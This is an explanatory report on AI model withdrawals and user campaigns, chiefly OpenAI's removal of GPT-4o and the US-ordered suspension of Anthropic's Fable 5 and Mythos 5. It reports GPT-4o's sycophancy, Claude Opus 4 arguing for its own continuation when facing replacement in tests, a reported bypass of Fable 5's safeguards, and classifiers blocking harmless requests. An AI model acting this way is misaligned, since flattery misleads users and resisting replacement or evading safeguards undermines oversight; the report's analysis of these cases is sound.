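# How AI labs should handle user campaigns to keep a model withdrawn for safety reasons

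## What does it mean to withdraw a model for safety reasons?

AI labs regularly stop offering models that people still use, sometimes because of harm to those people. The lab then faces a dilemma, because some users say the model helps them, it allegedly harmed others, and the lab earns money from both groups. The best-known case is GPT-4o, which OpenAI removed from ChatGPT in 2025, brought back and removed again. OpenAI (2026) says some paying subscribers had asked for it back because they preferred its conversational style and warmth. But there are also allegations of harm, including one over the death of a teenager, Adam Raine. *Friend or Tool?*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, quotes the allegation that ChatGPT worked exactly as designed when it validated his most self-destructive thoughts.

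Withdrawal for safety means ending or suspending access to a product because it causes or may cause harm, whether or not the maker gives that reason. Retirement means ending access to a model for any reason, including cost. Labs use "deprecation" for the announcement that comes before a retirement. Reinstatement means making a withdrawn product available again, with or without new conditions.

### Models, products and access

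An AI model is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes weights as the strengths of the connections between the nodes of a network, which training adjusts whenever the model makes mistakes. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model.

Labs keep training a model after its release, so one name can cover several sets of weights. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o inside ChatGPT in the model's first year. A dated snapshot, such as gpt-4o-2024-11-20, is one version frozen under a name that includes its date. A demand to "bring back" a model doesn't specify which version users want, and the versions may differ in the trait that made the model dangerous.

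The model is also distinct from the product around it. Bengio and Clare's team gives the example of GPT-5, which is a model, and ChatGPT, which is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and content processing. Outside software can call a model through a separate interface, the API. A lab that removes a model from its chat product takes it off the menu and sends the conversations to another model, but the weights can stay on the servers and API requests keep working. OpenAI did this with GPT-4o in February 2026. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, business customers kept the model for some weeks longer in custom versions of ChatGPT, and OpenAI lists two dated snapshots that will work in the API until 14 January 2027.

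Labs have a commercial reason to treat the API differently from the chat product, because retiring a model from the API breaks other companies' software. Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, searched public code for the changes developers made when a model they relied on was due to be retired, and estimated that 82% of the moves away from retired models came after the shutdown date. There may also be a safety reason, since people have little chance to bond with a model inside a program that sorts invoices. But people who want that bond can use the API too. When GPT-4o was first removed from ChatGPT in 2025, the programmer Simon Willison pointed out that it was still in the API and thought a small, determined group of users might follow it there. Removing a model only from the chat product reduces the number of people exposed to a hazard, probably by a lot, but some people remain exposed.

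All requests to an online model pass through servers that the lab or its partners control, so the lab can refuse them all. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* states, "Requests to retired models fail." In principle the switch takes minutes, but it can take longer. When OpenAI reversed a faulty update in April 2025, the full rollback took about a day because the company wanted to avoid causing new faults.

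Some labs publish a model's weights for anyone to download, and after that nobody can recall them. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can delete their copies, which deters casual users, but Bengio and colleagues note that motivated people can still find a copy that someone saved or posted elsewhere. The developer also cannot make those people install a fix. The question of how to answer a campaign for a model's return therefore arises only when the lab kept the weights to itself.

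A lab that withdraws a model can nearly always bring it back. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) promises to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. OpenAI tells developers that they may in some cases be able to pay for dedicated capacity to keep using a model after its shutdown date. Users know that a lab that declines to bring a model back is choosing not to.

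### Two hazards that come from conversation

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter users and agree with them even when doing so is inaccurate or against their interests. Suppose a man writes that he will put his redundancy pay into a friend's restaurant, though the friend won't show him the accounts. A sycophantic model tells him that loyalty like his is rare and that he should trust his instincts. A better model would ask why the friend won't share the accounts. The faulty update of April 2025 made GPT-4o more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that, besides flattering users, the model validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

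Emotional reliance is dependence on a model for comfort or company to a degree that may harm the user. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) lists exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of real relationships, well-being or obligations as a sign of it. Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that she has called in sick to her sister's birthday dinner so she can talk to it, since nobody else understands her. The chatbot would feed her reliance by telling her that these evenings are special and that it will always be there. It would do better to give a friendly reply and ask whether she could still make it for dessert.

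Sycophancy is a fault in the model that a lab can try to train out, but a user's reliance on the model continues after the model is withdrawn. Withdrawing the model may itself harm users who rely on it.

### Who withdraws a model, and why

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a model update because of a hazard. It finished releasing the update on a Friday, saw by Sunday that something was wrong, changed the system prompt that night as a stopgap and began the full rollback on Monday. Before the release, some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the small group of users who tried it liked it, and OpenAI followed the users' judgment. The company later called this "the wrong call". Users' approval is therefore poor evidence that a model is safe, at least when the suspected fault is that it is too good at pleasing them.

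Developers withdraw models far more often because of cost or low use than for safety. Anthropic says the cost and complexity of keeping models available grow roughly in line with the number it serves, and it gave this as the reason for retirements like that of Claude Opus 3 in January 2026. When OpenAI dropped two models from ChatGPT in May 2026, its *Model Release Notes* described them as older models "with limited usage". Developers usually give notice of such retirements. For models in the API, Anthropic promises at least 60 days, and OpenAI promises at least six months for most models, "unless safety or compliance concerns require a faster timeline".

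A government can also order a withdrawal. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received an export-control directive on 12 June 2026 that barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which it had released three days earlier. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. The reason for the order was a report that researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic disputed this reason and argued that other public models could find the same software flaws as Fable 5. The government lifted the order on 30 June, after Anthropic had trained a new filter against the technique.

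Real cases do not always fit one of these descriptions. When OpenAI announced the final removal of GPT-4o from ChatGPT, it wrote that better successors were in place and that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. It gave no safety reason, but three months earlier it had reported that clinicians found 39% to 52% fewer undesired answers from its new GPT-5 model than from GPT-4o in difficult mental health conversations. Cost, low use and hazard can all be reasons to withdraw the same model, and a company facing lawsuits has an incentive to mention only the first two. Outsiders can rarely tell how much each reason mattered.

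The reason a lab gives for withdrawing a model determines what a later campaign has to answer. If the lab cites cost, users can offer to pay more, and if it cites low use, they can sign a petition to show demand. Neither response makes the model safer, and a lab that mentions danger only after users have met its stated objections will look as if it is making excuses. People can propose conditions for the model's return only if the lab has named the specific danger those conditions should control. Because the government's complaint about Fable 5 concerned one technique, Anthropic could build a filter to block that technique, even though the company thought the complaint was weak. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the filter worked in over 99% of cases, and users had the model back on 1 July.

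### How drug regulation handles the same problem

Medicine has dealt for much longer than AI with products that help some people and injure others, and it has written rules for them. In the United States, a company cannot market a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) finds it safe and effective. The FDA's *Benefit-Risk Assessment for New Drug and Biological Products* (2023) explains that because every drug can have adverse effects, a company shows that a drug is safe by showing that its benefits outweigh its risks. That judgment depends on the illness and the alternatives. The agency may accept a serious risk in a drug for people whom no other treatment helps, but is likely to refuse the same risk where many safer treatments exist.

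The FDA makes this judgement for a whole population of patients, and says it may reject a drug "even if some patients might be willing to accept such risks". It is more likely to approve a drug when doctors can identify in advance the patients who would benefit most or face the least risk.

The FDA continues to weigh a drug's benefits against its risks after approval, because rare harms often show up only once many people take the drug. When doctors, patients and manufacturers report such harms, the FDA can require a boxed warning, the most prominent kind on a drug's label. It can also require a Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS), a safety programme that may, for instance, require doctors to complete training or patients to enrol. FDA's *Roles of Different Participants in REMS* states that drugs with such a programme would not be on the market without it. The step beyond these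 measures is withdrawal, in which the manufacturer takes the drug off the market itself or the FDA revokes its approval after offering the company a hearing.

A company may voluntarily withdraw a product that the regulator was willing to keep on sale. The FDA approved Lotronex, a treatment for irritable bowel syndrome, in February 2000. By November it had numerous reports of serious harm, including 70 cases of bowel damage from poor blood flow, obstructed or ruptured bowel, or death. Many people wrote to the FDA to complain about the drug's withdrawal, and Janet Woodcock, the head of the agency's drug centre, replied in *Letter Regarding Lotronex from Dr. Janet Woodcock* (2000). She told them that the FDA had offered the manufacturer, Glaxo Wellcome, a restricted distribution programme that would have kept the drug on sale, but the company had chosen to withdraw it.

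### Where the comparison with drugs is weak

Much of this system depends on a prescribing doctor, who decides who gets the drug, watches for trouble and can stop the treatment. A chatbot has no prescriber, and most of its users have no diagnosis to establish what the model is supposed to treat. Without a diagnosis, it is hard to define the "intended population", let alone identify the people in it for whom the benefits outweigh the risks.

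Labs also do not have to prove a benefit in controlled trials before releasing a model, though they do run some experiments. OpenAI took part in a controlled study of ChatGPT's emotional effects, and *Chatbot Use Creates Emotional Bonds* reports that it included nearly 1,000 people and lasted 28 days. The study varied how people talked to the chatbot. It did not test whether one model relieves loneliness better than its successor does, or better than no chatbot at all. A campaign to bring back a particular model would need that evidence, but mostly has users' own testimony. Such testimony is good evidence about a painkiller, but weaker evidence about a model whose fault is telling people what they like to hear.

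Glaxo Wellcome dealt with a regulator, whereas a lab that withdraws a chat model usually judges its own product, with its own revenue at stake. But the lab has one advantage over a drug company, which is that it can keep the model and change the safeguards. For example, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards, and Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, to a small group of trusted cybersecurity partners.

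Unlike other withdrawn products, a model can talk to its users about its own removal. Anthropic reports that in fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued for its continued existence when it faced replacement, and engaged in concerning misaligned behaviour when the scenario left it no other option. Anthropic also interviews models before it retires them. Claude Sonnet 3.6 was mostly neutral about its retirement, but asked the company to give more support to users who had grown attached to particular models. None of this shows a model inciting a real campaign, but a distressed user may well ask the chatbot whether the lab is wrong to withdraw it, and a sycophantic model will tend to agree.

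## What happened when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o?

OpenAI released GPT-4o on 13 May 2024 and kept it in ChatGPT for 641 days. It was the default model for the first 451. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) reports that no default except the original ChatGPT model had lasted longer. Part of GPT-4o's appeal came from how OpenAI trained it. The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2026 (reprinted by To Vima) that researchers showed ChatGPT users millions of pairs of slightly different answers and used their preferences to train updates to the model. People inside the company credited GPT-4o with large jumps in daily users.

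### The faulty update and the first removal

Training a model on what people like can teach it to flatter them. OpenAI trains its models by scoring their answers and adjusting the models towards the high-scoring ones. For the GPT-4o update of 25 April 2025, it added a score based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the influence of the main score, which had limited sycophancy. None of its pre-release tests specifically tracked sycophancy. One user asked the updated model whether they were among the smartest, kindest and most morally correct people ever to live, and it replied that they might be closer to that than they realised.

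OpenAI began rolling back the bad update on 28 April and returned users to a version from March. The Journal reported that this version was still sycophantic. It was less so than the withdrawn update, and OpenAI kept it as the default for another three months.

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without notice. Its release notes presented GPT-5 as a simplification, a single system that would switch between models automatically. According to the Journal, the press had by then begun to report on users with delusions. Wu records that OpenAI had GPT-4o write its own eulogy during the launch demonstration.

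Users flooded a question-and-answer session that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, held on Reddit. He wrote, "ok, we hear you all on 4o" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*). Within days OpenAI gave the model back to paying subscribers. Altman also promised them ample notice before any future retirement (Nairametrics, 2026, *OpenAI to retire older ChatGPT models including GPT‑4o on February 13*). OpenAI had learned from the protest how much people wanted GPT-4o, but not whether it was safe.

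### GPT-4o as a paid option

OpenAI restored GPT-4o as a legacy option, a setting that lets users of a chat product choose an older model. It required a subscription costing at least $20 a month, and by early 2026 subscribers had to pick the model from a sub-menu for each new chat. OpenAI later said that some of them had needed more time to move creative work and other tasks to a new model. It set no end date, though one would have been natural if that was the purpose. Altman said only that the company would watch how many people used the model.

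Anyone who could pay could use GPT-4o, including people who had never used it before. OpenAI could have limited access to existing users, so that the group could only shrink. Instead it relied on price and inconvenience, which probably reduced the number of people exposed, since free users lost the model and casual subscribers had little reason to look for it. But a person who pays $20 a month and changes a setting before every conversation is more likely to be attached to the model than one who doesn't. The arrangement therefore kept out many people at little risk and let in those most likely to rely on the model emotionally.

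Because OpenAI had set no end date, it also repeatedly reassured users that GPT-4o would stay available. At a livestreamed question session in late October 2025, questions about GPT-4o outnumbered all others. Altman said that the model was "causing some users harm that they really didn't want", but also that paying adults would keep it, at least for now. The #keep4o movement's *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026) quotes him as saying at the same event that OpenAI had "no plans to sunset 4o", and reports that a spokesperson said in November that there was no schedule for removing the model from ChatGPT. Another campaign page, *Why Keep4o / Timeline*, mentions a December email in which OpenAI told users that GPT-4o would stay on the web even if API access ended. Several of these statements come only from the campaign's own records, and the ones with known wording left OpenAI room to change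 its mind, but a subscriber who heard them all could reasonably have renewed for a year.

### Sending sensitive conversations to another model

While GPT-4o was a paid option, OpenAI also tried to make it less dangerous. On 2 September 2025, OpenAI announced its plan in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025). It would use ChatGPT's existing router, the software that chooses which model answers, to detect signs of acute distress and pass those conversations to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had selected. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before answering, and OpenAI's tests had shown that they followed safety guidelines more consistently.

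In late September, subscribers noticed that some replies did not sound like GPT-4o. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, then explained in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025) that a router judged each message separately and temporarily switched some to another model. ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked. Turley said the switch applied to "sensitive and emotional topics", a category that The Decoder noted is much broader than acute distress. TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* reported that users could not turn the router off. On 3 October, OpenAI began sending the sensitive messages to GPT-5 Instant, a faster model that it had trained to handle them as well as the reasoning model did.

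The router was better designed than the paid option because it responded to danger. Subscribers could still use GPT-4o for a recipe or a short story, but not for the kind of conversation in which clinicians preferred GPT-5's answers. However, the router sometimes switched models unnecessarily and sometimes failed to switch when it should have. Campaigners complained that almost any personal language triggered it, and they report that Altman conceded in October that it had been "too restrictive".

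The router probably also missed a good deal. Suppose a man spends four hours every evening telling GPT-4o about his day. He is cheerful and no single message would worry anyone, so the router doesn't intervene while he gradually stops seeing his friends. Checking individual messages can catch a crisis, but emotional reliance builds up over months of messages that each seem harmless. The router can also miss sycophancy, because a user can ask for praise of a bad business plan without showing any distress.

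Some users also learned to avoid the router. The #keep4o movement surveyed 604 people and reports that disabled users often avoided ChatGPT during crises because they found its interventions disempowering. The respondents were volunteers in a campaign against the router, so the survey can't show how common this was. But if even a few people did this, the safeguard drove them away from ChatGPT during the crises it was meant to help with.

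OpenAI made matters worse by the way it introduced the rerouting. It announced a narrow version in advance, then tested a wider one on paying customers and explained it only after they complained. It could have labelled every rerouted reply from the start. Subscribers saw this as secrecy, which gave the campaign a second grievance, and a new petition asked OpenAI to stop passing off other models as GPT-4o.

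### The reasons OpenAI gave and the reasons reported

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that the model's successors had improved and now had settings for warmth and tone, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

The Journal reported another reason. According to people briefed on the decision, officials said in internal meetings that they were dropping GPT-4o partly because its potential for harm was difficult to contain, and they preferred to move users to safer alternatives. These sources are anonymous and may have had their own motives, but their account fits what OpenAI had said and done publicly. Altman had said in October that the model harmed some users, and the router was an attempt to contain that harm. The week before the Journal's report, a judge had consolidated 13 lawsuits over ChatGPT users who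 had died or come to harm.

If the Journal's sources are right, OpenAI left out the reason that would have mattered most to someone deciding whether to look for GPT-4o elsewhere.

In November 2025 an OpenAI staff member who posts as Roon wrote that he hoped GPT-4o would die soon. VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026* reports that he later apologised for the phrasing but defended the reasoning. He argued that the campaign was evidence of the problem, because the model had become so good at catering to people that they resisted its retirement. This argument goes too far, because people also protest when a company discontinues a product that works well, and by this reasoning no amount of user support could count in a model's favour.

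### Did only 0.1% of users want it?

OpenAI published a percentage, 0.1%, but not the number of people it represented. Quiroz-Gutierrez put the total at about 100,000, assuming 100 million daily users, while the Journal said it could be hundreds of thousands. If the percentage applies to the 800 million users that campaigners cite, the total is 800,000.

Campaigners object that most of the people counted in the 0.1% figure could not have chosen GPT-4o, because free users had no access to it. If one user in twenty paid, for example, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who had the choice. In the petition *Save GPT-4o*, published on 1 February 2026, they also argue that OpenAI pushed the figure down through "forced migration", since ChatGPT kept switching users to GPT-5 models and users had to switch back by hand.

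The first objection is right about what the figure measures. It shows how small a part of ChatGPT's business GPT-4o had become, but reveals little about demand among subscribers. The second is also plausible, since people tend to stay with a default. But OpenAI counted people "choosing" GPT-4o, so it may have included those whose messages it rerouted. A daily figure also leaves out anyone who used the model once or twice a week.

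Even the right number would not have shown whether the model was good for its users, or how much they would suffer from losing it. The users who remained in February had paid for a subscription, picked the model from a sub-menu and put up with a router, so they were probably the most attached.

### Fifteen days' notice

OpenAI let every subscriber use GPT-4o without new limits until the last day. People briefed on the decision told the Journal that staff expected some users to be upset and had worked on how to announce the retirement respectfully. The notice gave people time to save their conversations and try other models. OpenAI also moved existing chats to newer models so nobody lost them.

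Fifteen days was short by the standards of OpenAI's other retirements.

| What OpenAI withdrew | Announced | Ended | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o in ChatGPT, first removal | 7 August 2025 | 7 August 2025 | None |
| GPT-4o in ChatGPT, second removal | 29 January 2026 | 13 February 2026 | 15 days |
| GPT-4.5 in ChatGPT | 28 May 2026 | 27 June 2026 | 30 days |
| o3 in ChatGPT | 28 May 2026 | 26 August 2026 | 90 days |
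| Last dated GPT-4o snapshots in the API | 14 October 2026 | 14 January 2027 | 92 days |

Business and education customers could use GPT-4o until 3 April 2026, seven weeks longer than individual subscribers, who were the most likely to have an emotional bond with it. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT users fear GPT-4o will soon be removed* had interpreted Altman's earlier assurance to mean that users would get months of warning.

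A short notice period makes sense for a dangerous model, because each extra week exposes people to it. Low use and better successors explain it less well, since both reasons applied equally to o3. The timing therefore fits the reported reason better than the stated ones, though OpenAI may have lengthened its notice periods after the reaction in February.

The notice also did little to prepare people who depended on the model. Brandon Estrella, a 42-year-old marketer in Arizona, told the Journal that GPT-4o had talked him out of a suicide attempt and that he cried when he learned it would be retired. Stephanie Johnson, a clinical psychologist whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, thought healthy users might be fine but some others could grieve as they would for a friend. OpenAI published a help document about the frustration of losing a familiar experience and consulted its council of well-being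 experts, but it did not reduce access gradually.

Some events in those two weeks also made the loss harder to accept. OpenAI retired the model the day before Valentine's Day, which people in romantic relationships with GPT-4o took as a cruel joke. An OpenAI employee advertised a "4o Funeral Celebration" on a San Francisco beach, according to the campaign's press release. Campaigners also allege that OpenAI instructed GPT-4o to present the move to a newer model as positive, safe and beneficial. If so, some users who turned to GPT-4o for comfort about its removal were given OpenAI's view by a model they trusted.

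### The API and the outside services

GPT-4o stayed in the API after February, and anyone with a developer account can use it there, including businesses that want to resell access. One such business, gpt4oll, advertises its website *GPT-4o for all* to people who miss "the model everyone loved". The site offers saved conversations, web search and image understanding. Customers with their own API key pay $4 a month plus OpenAI's usage charges, and the plan with the highest limits costs $28. Tom's Guide had already pointed readers to Poe, a service that hosts many companies' chatbots.

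Displacement is the movement of users from a withdrawn product to a substitute, which may be safer or more dangerous. Most GPT-4o users presumably switched to a newer model in ChatGPT. Those who kept using GPT-4o through an outside service lost ChatGPT's router, parental controls and break reminders. An outside service can build its own safeguards, but a company that sells GPT-4o to people who resented the router has little reason to build a similar one.

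These customers also get a somewhat different version of GPT-4o from the one they lost. In March 2025 OpenAI offered developers the version then running in ChatGPT, under the name chatgpt-4o-latest, and planned to bring its improvements to a dated snapshot. Wu found that OpenAI had still not done so by August 2026. OpenAI removed chatgpt-4o-latest on 17 February 2026, four days after the retirement from ChatGPT, and the newest snapshot left in the API dated from November 2024. Business software could therefore keep using GPT-4o, but not the version that most users had been talking to.

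### Home-made imitations

Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in the week of the retirement that some users were training copies of GPT-4o on their own computers, using the API. The usual method is to send the original model many prompts, save its answers, and train a model with public weights to answer in the same way. Campaigners behind the petition *Open Source GPT-4o* promised guides to a small "beginner-friendly" version and a larger one based on DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight Chinese model.

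A copy made like this is likely to pick up GPT-4o's tone more easily than its abilities. If the saved answers are full of flattery, the copy will learn to flatter. It will have no router unless its owner adds one, and if it starts to encourage someone's delusions, OpenAI can't see or undo this. The advance notice and the open API made such copies easier to build, since users knew the model was going and could still collect its answers. OpenAI could have prevented some of this by closing the API at the same time, but that would have broken the software of customers who had nothing to do with the dispute.

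### The campaign since February 2026

Three days before the retirement, the #keep4o movement demanded that OpenAI restore the model, release its weights and apologise. Campaigners threatened to cancel their subscriptions together on 13 February, but OpenAI went ahead with the retirement. On 28 February more than thirty people held a vigil outside its San Francisco headquarters. They brought placards, several hundred paper cranes and printed messages about how GPT-4o had helped people in their daily lives. One participant wrote afterwards that they had made their demands and left with nothing, according to the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 in *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026).

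The largest petition began in April 2025, before the first removal, and asks OpenAI to keep GPT-4o available in ChatGPT and the API. It passed 20,000 signatures after the January notice and had 23,930 on 11 October 2026, so it has grown slowly since the retirement. Petitions asking OpenAI to release the weights have drawn far fewer signatures. *Save GPT-4o* had 472 on the same date, and *Open Source GPT-4o* had 1,234 on 14 February, according to its organiser (Damore, 2026, *Open Source GPT-4o Petition*). These totals show a small but persistent group. They are a poor guide to how many people miss the model, because signing takes a minute and most users of any product never sign anything.

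In late July 2026 a coalition called opensource4o, led by an Austrian digital rights organisation, asked OpenAI to publish the weights of the March 2025 version of GPT-4o under a licence that would let anyone use them. It cited OpenAI's ratings of GPT-4o as a low risk for cyberattacks, biological weapons and autonomous behaviour. But those ratings date from August 2024, before the March 2025 version existed, and they do not cover sycophancy or emotional reliance. If OpenAI was not ready to decide, the coalition wanted it to at least promise publicly not to delete the model.

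On 7 October a long-standing supporter who posts as BlueBeba proposed that OpenAI adopt an archive policy for all retired models, under which it would release only the finished weights and keep its training data and methods private. 量子位 observed that the campaign had asked for less and less over time, and that OpenAI had not responded. But some campaigners still want GPT-4o restored, and *On the impact of removal, the failure of replacements* makes a formal case for this with 645 survey responses and more than 1,300 testimonies.

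OpenAI has also been ending API access to GPT-4o. The original snapshot, from May 2024, was due to shut down on 23 October 2026, according to an OpenAI email that a developer posted on the company's forum under the title *Deprecation notice*. OpenAI's deprecations page no longer lists that snapshot among upcoming shutdowns. As of 4 December 2026, the two later snapshots, from August and November 2024, were still due to shut down on 14 January 2027, according to Digital Matters' *AI Model Deadlines, December 15 to January 22* (2026). OpenAI recommends GPT-6 Luna as their replacement.

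OpenAI gave three months' notice of the January shutdown instead of its usual six. Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) points out that OpenAI gave no reason, and a user of the OpenAI Developer Forum complained about the short notice. A hazard specific to GPT-4o is probably not the reason, since the same announcement covers GPT-4.1 and two smaller models. Customised versions of GPT-4o that developers trained on OpenAI's servers will stop working on the same day, but imitations that people run on their own computers will keep working.

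## How have other AI withdrawals and returns been handled?

OpenAI could choose when to remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT, but Anthropic had only a few hours to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after the US government's order of 12 June 2026. Fable 5 later came back for everyone, but Mythos 5 came back only for selected organisations. Two makers of companion chatbots, Replika and Character.AI, have also taken away something their users were attached to. Anthropic has kept one retired model, Claude Opus 3, available to all paying users.

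### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The suspension began when researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, reported a way round Fable 5's safeguards. According to Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, Amazon's chief executive reportedly raised the matter with senior officials on 11 June. In *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026), an Anthropic source says the government phoned at 1 p.m. the next day and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. Anthropic did not do so, and the formal order arrived at about 5:30 p.m. Users had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m.

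The two sides disagree about whether Anthropic could have avoided this. David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that he refused. Anthropic objected that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow flaw. It argued that if such a flaw justified a recall, almost no lab could release a new model. Both accounts may be true, since Amodei could have refused because he thought there was too little evidence.

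The best-organised protest came from cybersecurity professionals. On Sunday 14 June, a group led by Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook, published an open letter asking the government to lift the order. Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) reported over 40 signatories that evening. SC Media later counted 126, including at least 26 current or former heads of security and 21 chief executives.

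The signatories argued that Fable 5 was good at security work but not uniquely good. They wrote that other models, including a Chinese one with public weights, could do what had alarmed the government. If they were right, the order took a tool away from defenders without hindering attackers. Anthropic later tested the claim and found that several weaker models could reproduce the results in Amazon's report. Anthropic stood to benefit from that finding, but anyone with access to the same models and the report could check it.

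Zack Korman, who co-founded a security start-up, complained that the letter contradicted itself. Its statements are in tension, because defenders lose little when the government removes a model that does nothing special. The signatories could reply that Fable 5 was the better tool overall, even though the reported flaw gave attackers nothing new. Korman also pointed out that most defenders had no access to Mythos.

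This campaign had two advantages over the one for GPT-4o. The lab sided with the campaigners, and the campaigners were experts on the hazard who argued about the hazard itself. Testimony about how much they liked Fable 5 would have been irrelevant.

### Did the letter or the fix bring Fable 5 back?

The order of events suggests that the government lifted the controls because of the fix rather than the letter. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), Sacks wrote on 13 June, the day before the letter appeared, that the administration wanted to lift the restriction once Anthropic had dealt with the flaw. Anthropic then trained a safety classifier, a small AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks the ones that look dangerous. By the company's own figures, it stops the technique in over 99% of cases. The government then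 lifted the controls.

But Anthropic also made promises, which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick listed in his letter ending the controls. According to the letter, which Reuters saw and The Jerusalem Post's *Curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models lifted by US Commerce Department* quotes, Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks proactively, work with the government on standards and future releases, and report malicious activity. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) adds that Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls if the company failed to meet its commitments.

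Two further facts suggest that the classifier was not the only reason the government cleared Fable 5. The government let Mythos 5 return on 26 June, four days before it cleared Fable 5. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards by design, so a better filter on Fable 5 can't explain that decision. The government was instead relying on limits on who could use Mythos 5. And according to Anthropic, testers at the Department of Commerce found both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. If so, the classifier may have mattered less for improving safety than for giving Anthropic a condition it could show it had met.

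The letter may still have helped by making a long suspension harder to defend, but there were other pressures to end it. European politicians were citing the shutdown as a reason to depend less on American technology, and Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, notes that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and had good reason to settle the dispute. One case isn't enough to separate these influences. But the signatories had asked the government simply to lift its order, and the return came with a new filter and a list of commitments, close to what Sacks had asked for before they wrote the letter.

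### What the fix cost users

A classifier that separates harmful requests from harmless ones will make mistakes in both directions. Anthropic deliberately sets its classifier to also block some requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin. A trick that gets past the classifier may then unlock only requests in that margin. Anthropic had made the margin wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, and it believes the technique Amazon reported unlocked only requests within it.

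The classifier also stops many innocent users. If one request in 10,000 is malicious and a classifier wrongly flags 1% of the rest, it will stop about a hundred innocent requests for every malicious one. One of those hundred might come from a programmer asking why a login page crashes when someone types a long name. Fable 5 tells users when their request is blocked and passes it to a less capable model, which at the time was Claude Opus 4.8.

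Anthropic said at launch that the safeguards came into play in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, according to Engadget's *Anthropic's Fable AI brings the capabilities of its unreleased Mythos model*. The company acknowledged that the new classifier flagged harmless coding and debugging requests more often, but its announcement gave no figure for the increase. *Fable’s Return and Fallout* describes complaints within days of the return that the model had got worse, with coding tasks more restricted and basic biology questions blocked.

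Anthropic later relaxed some of these restrictions. In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), it reported that a retrained classifier had cut the number of biology requests passed to a weaker model by about 85%. Anthropic had also reviewed its rules with outside experts and specified which uses were harmless. But it still tells users of Fable 5.2, the current version, to expect high rates of rerouting for cybersecurity requests.

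A lab that brings a model back with a crude safeguard can refine it later if it treats wrongly blocked requests as a fault to fix. Users of GPT-4o had made a similar complaint about OpenAI's router. Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic told users when it switched models and published a figure for the improvement in biology.

Anthropic is also trying to settle in advance how serious a flaw must be before anyone acts on it. With Amazon, Microsoft and Google, it is drafting a scale that would score a method of bypassing a model's safeguards by how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps, how easy it is to use, and how easily people can find it. If this scale had existed in June, the company and the government might have argued over the flaw's score instead of whether it was "serious". Sycophancy and emotional reliance would need a different scale, but a lab could draft one before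 its next withdrawal.

### Verified access to stronger models

A lab can also supply a dangerous model only to users it has checked, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5. Anthropic had set up Project Glasswing in April 2026 to give organisations that protect important software a head start over attackers, and by June it had about 200 members. After the suspension, Mythos 5 went back first to US organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure, while foreign partners had to wait, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*.

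Anthropic has since widened access in steps. In August, it began letting business customers use Mythos 5 to scan their own code and suggest repairs, but not give the model other instructions (*Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, 2026). Anthropic reasons that the risk is greatest when a user can talk to the model directly and steer it. In October, it introduced three levels of access for security teams that pass a check (*Cyber Verification Program*). The newest version, Mythos 5.2, is open to vetted security teams and life scientists, and by default Anthropic keeps their data for 30 days to look for misuse.

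These checks can fail. In April, outsiders used information from a data breach to get into an earlier Mythos model, according to Tom's Hardware. The checks also give considerable power to whoever runs them. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argues that AI companies now help decide which defenders get the best tools. Altman, whose company had to limit GPT-5.6 to approved partners, objected to "the government picking the customers".

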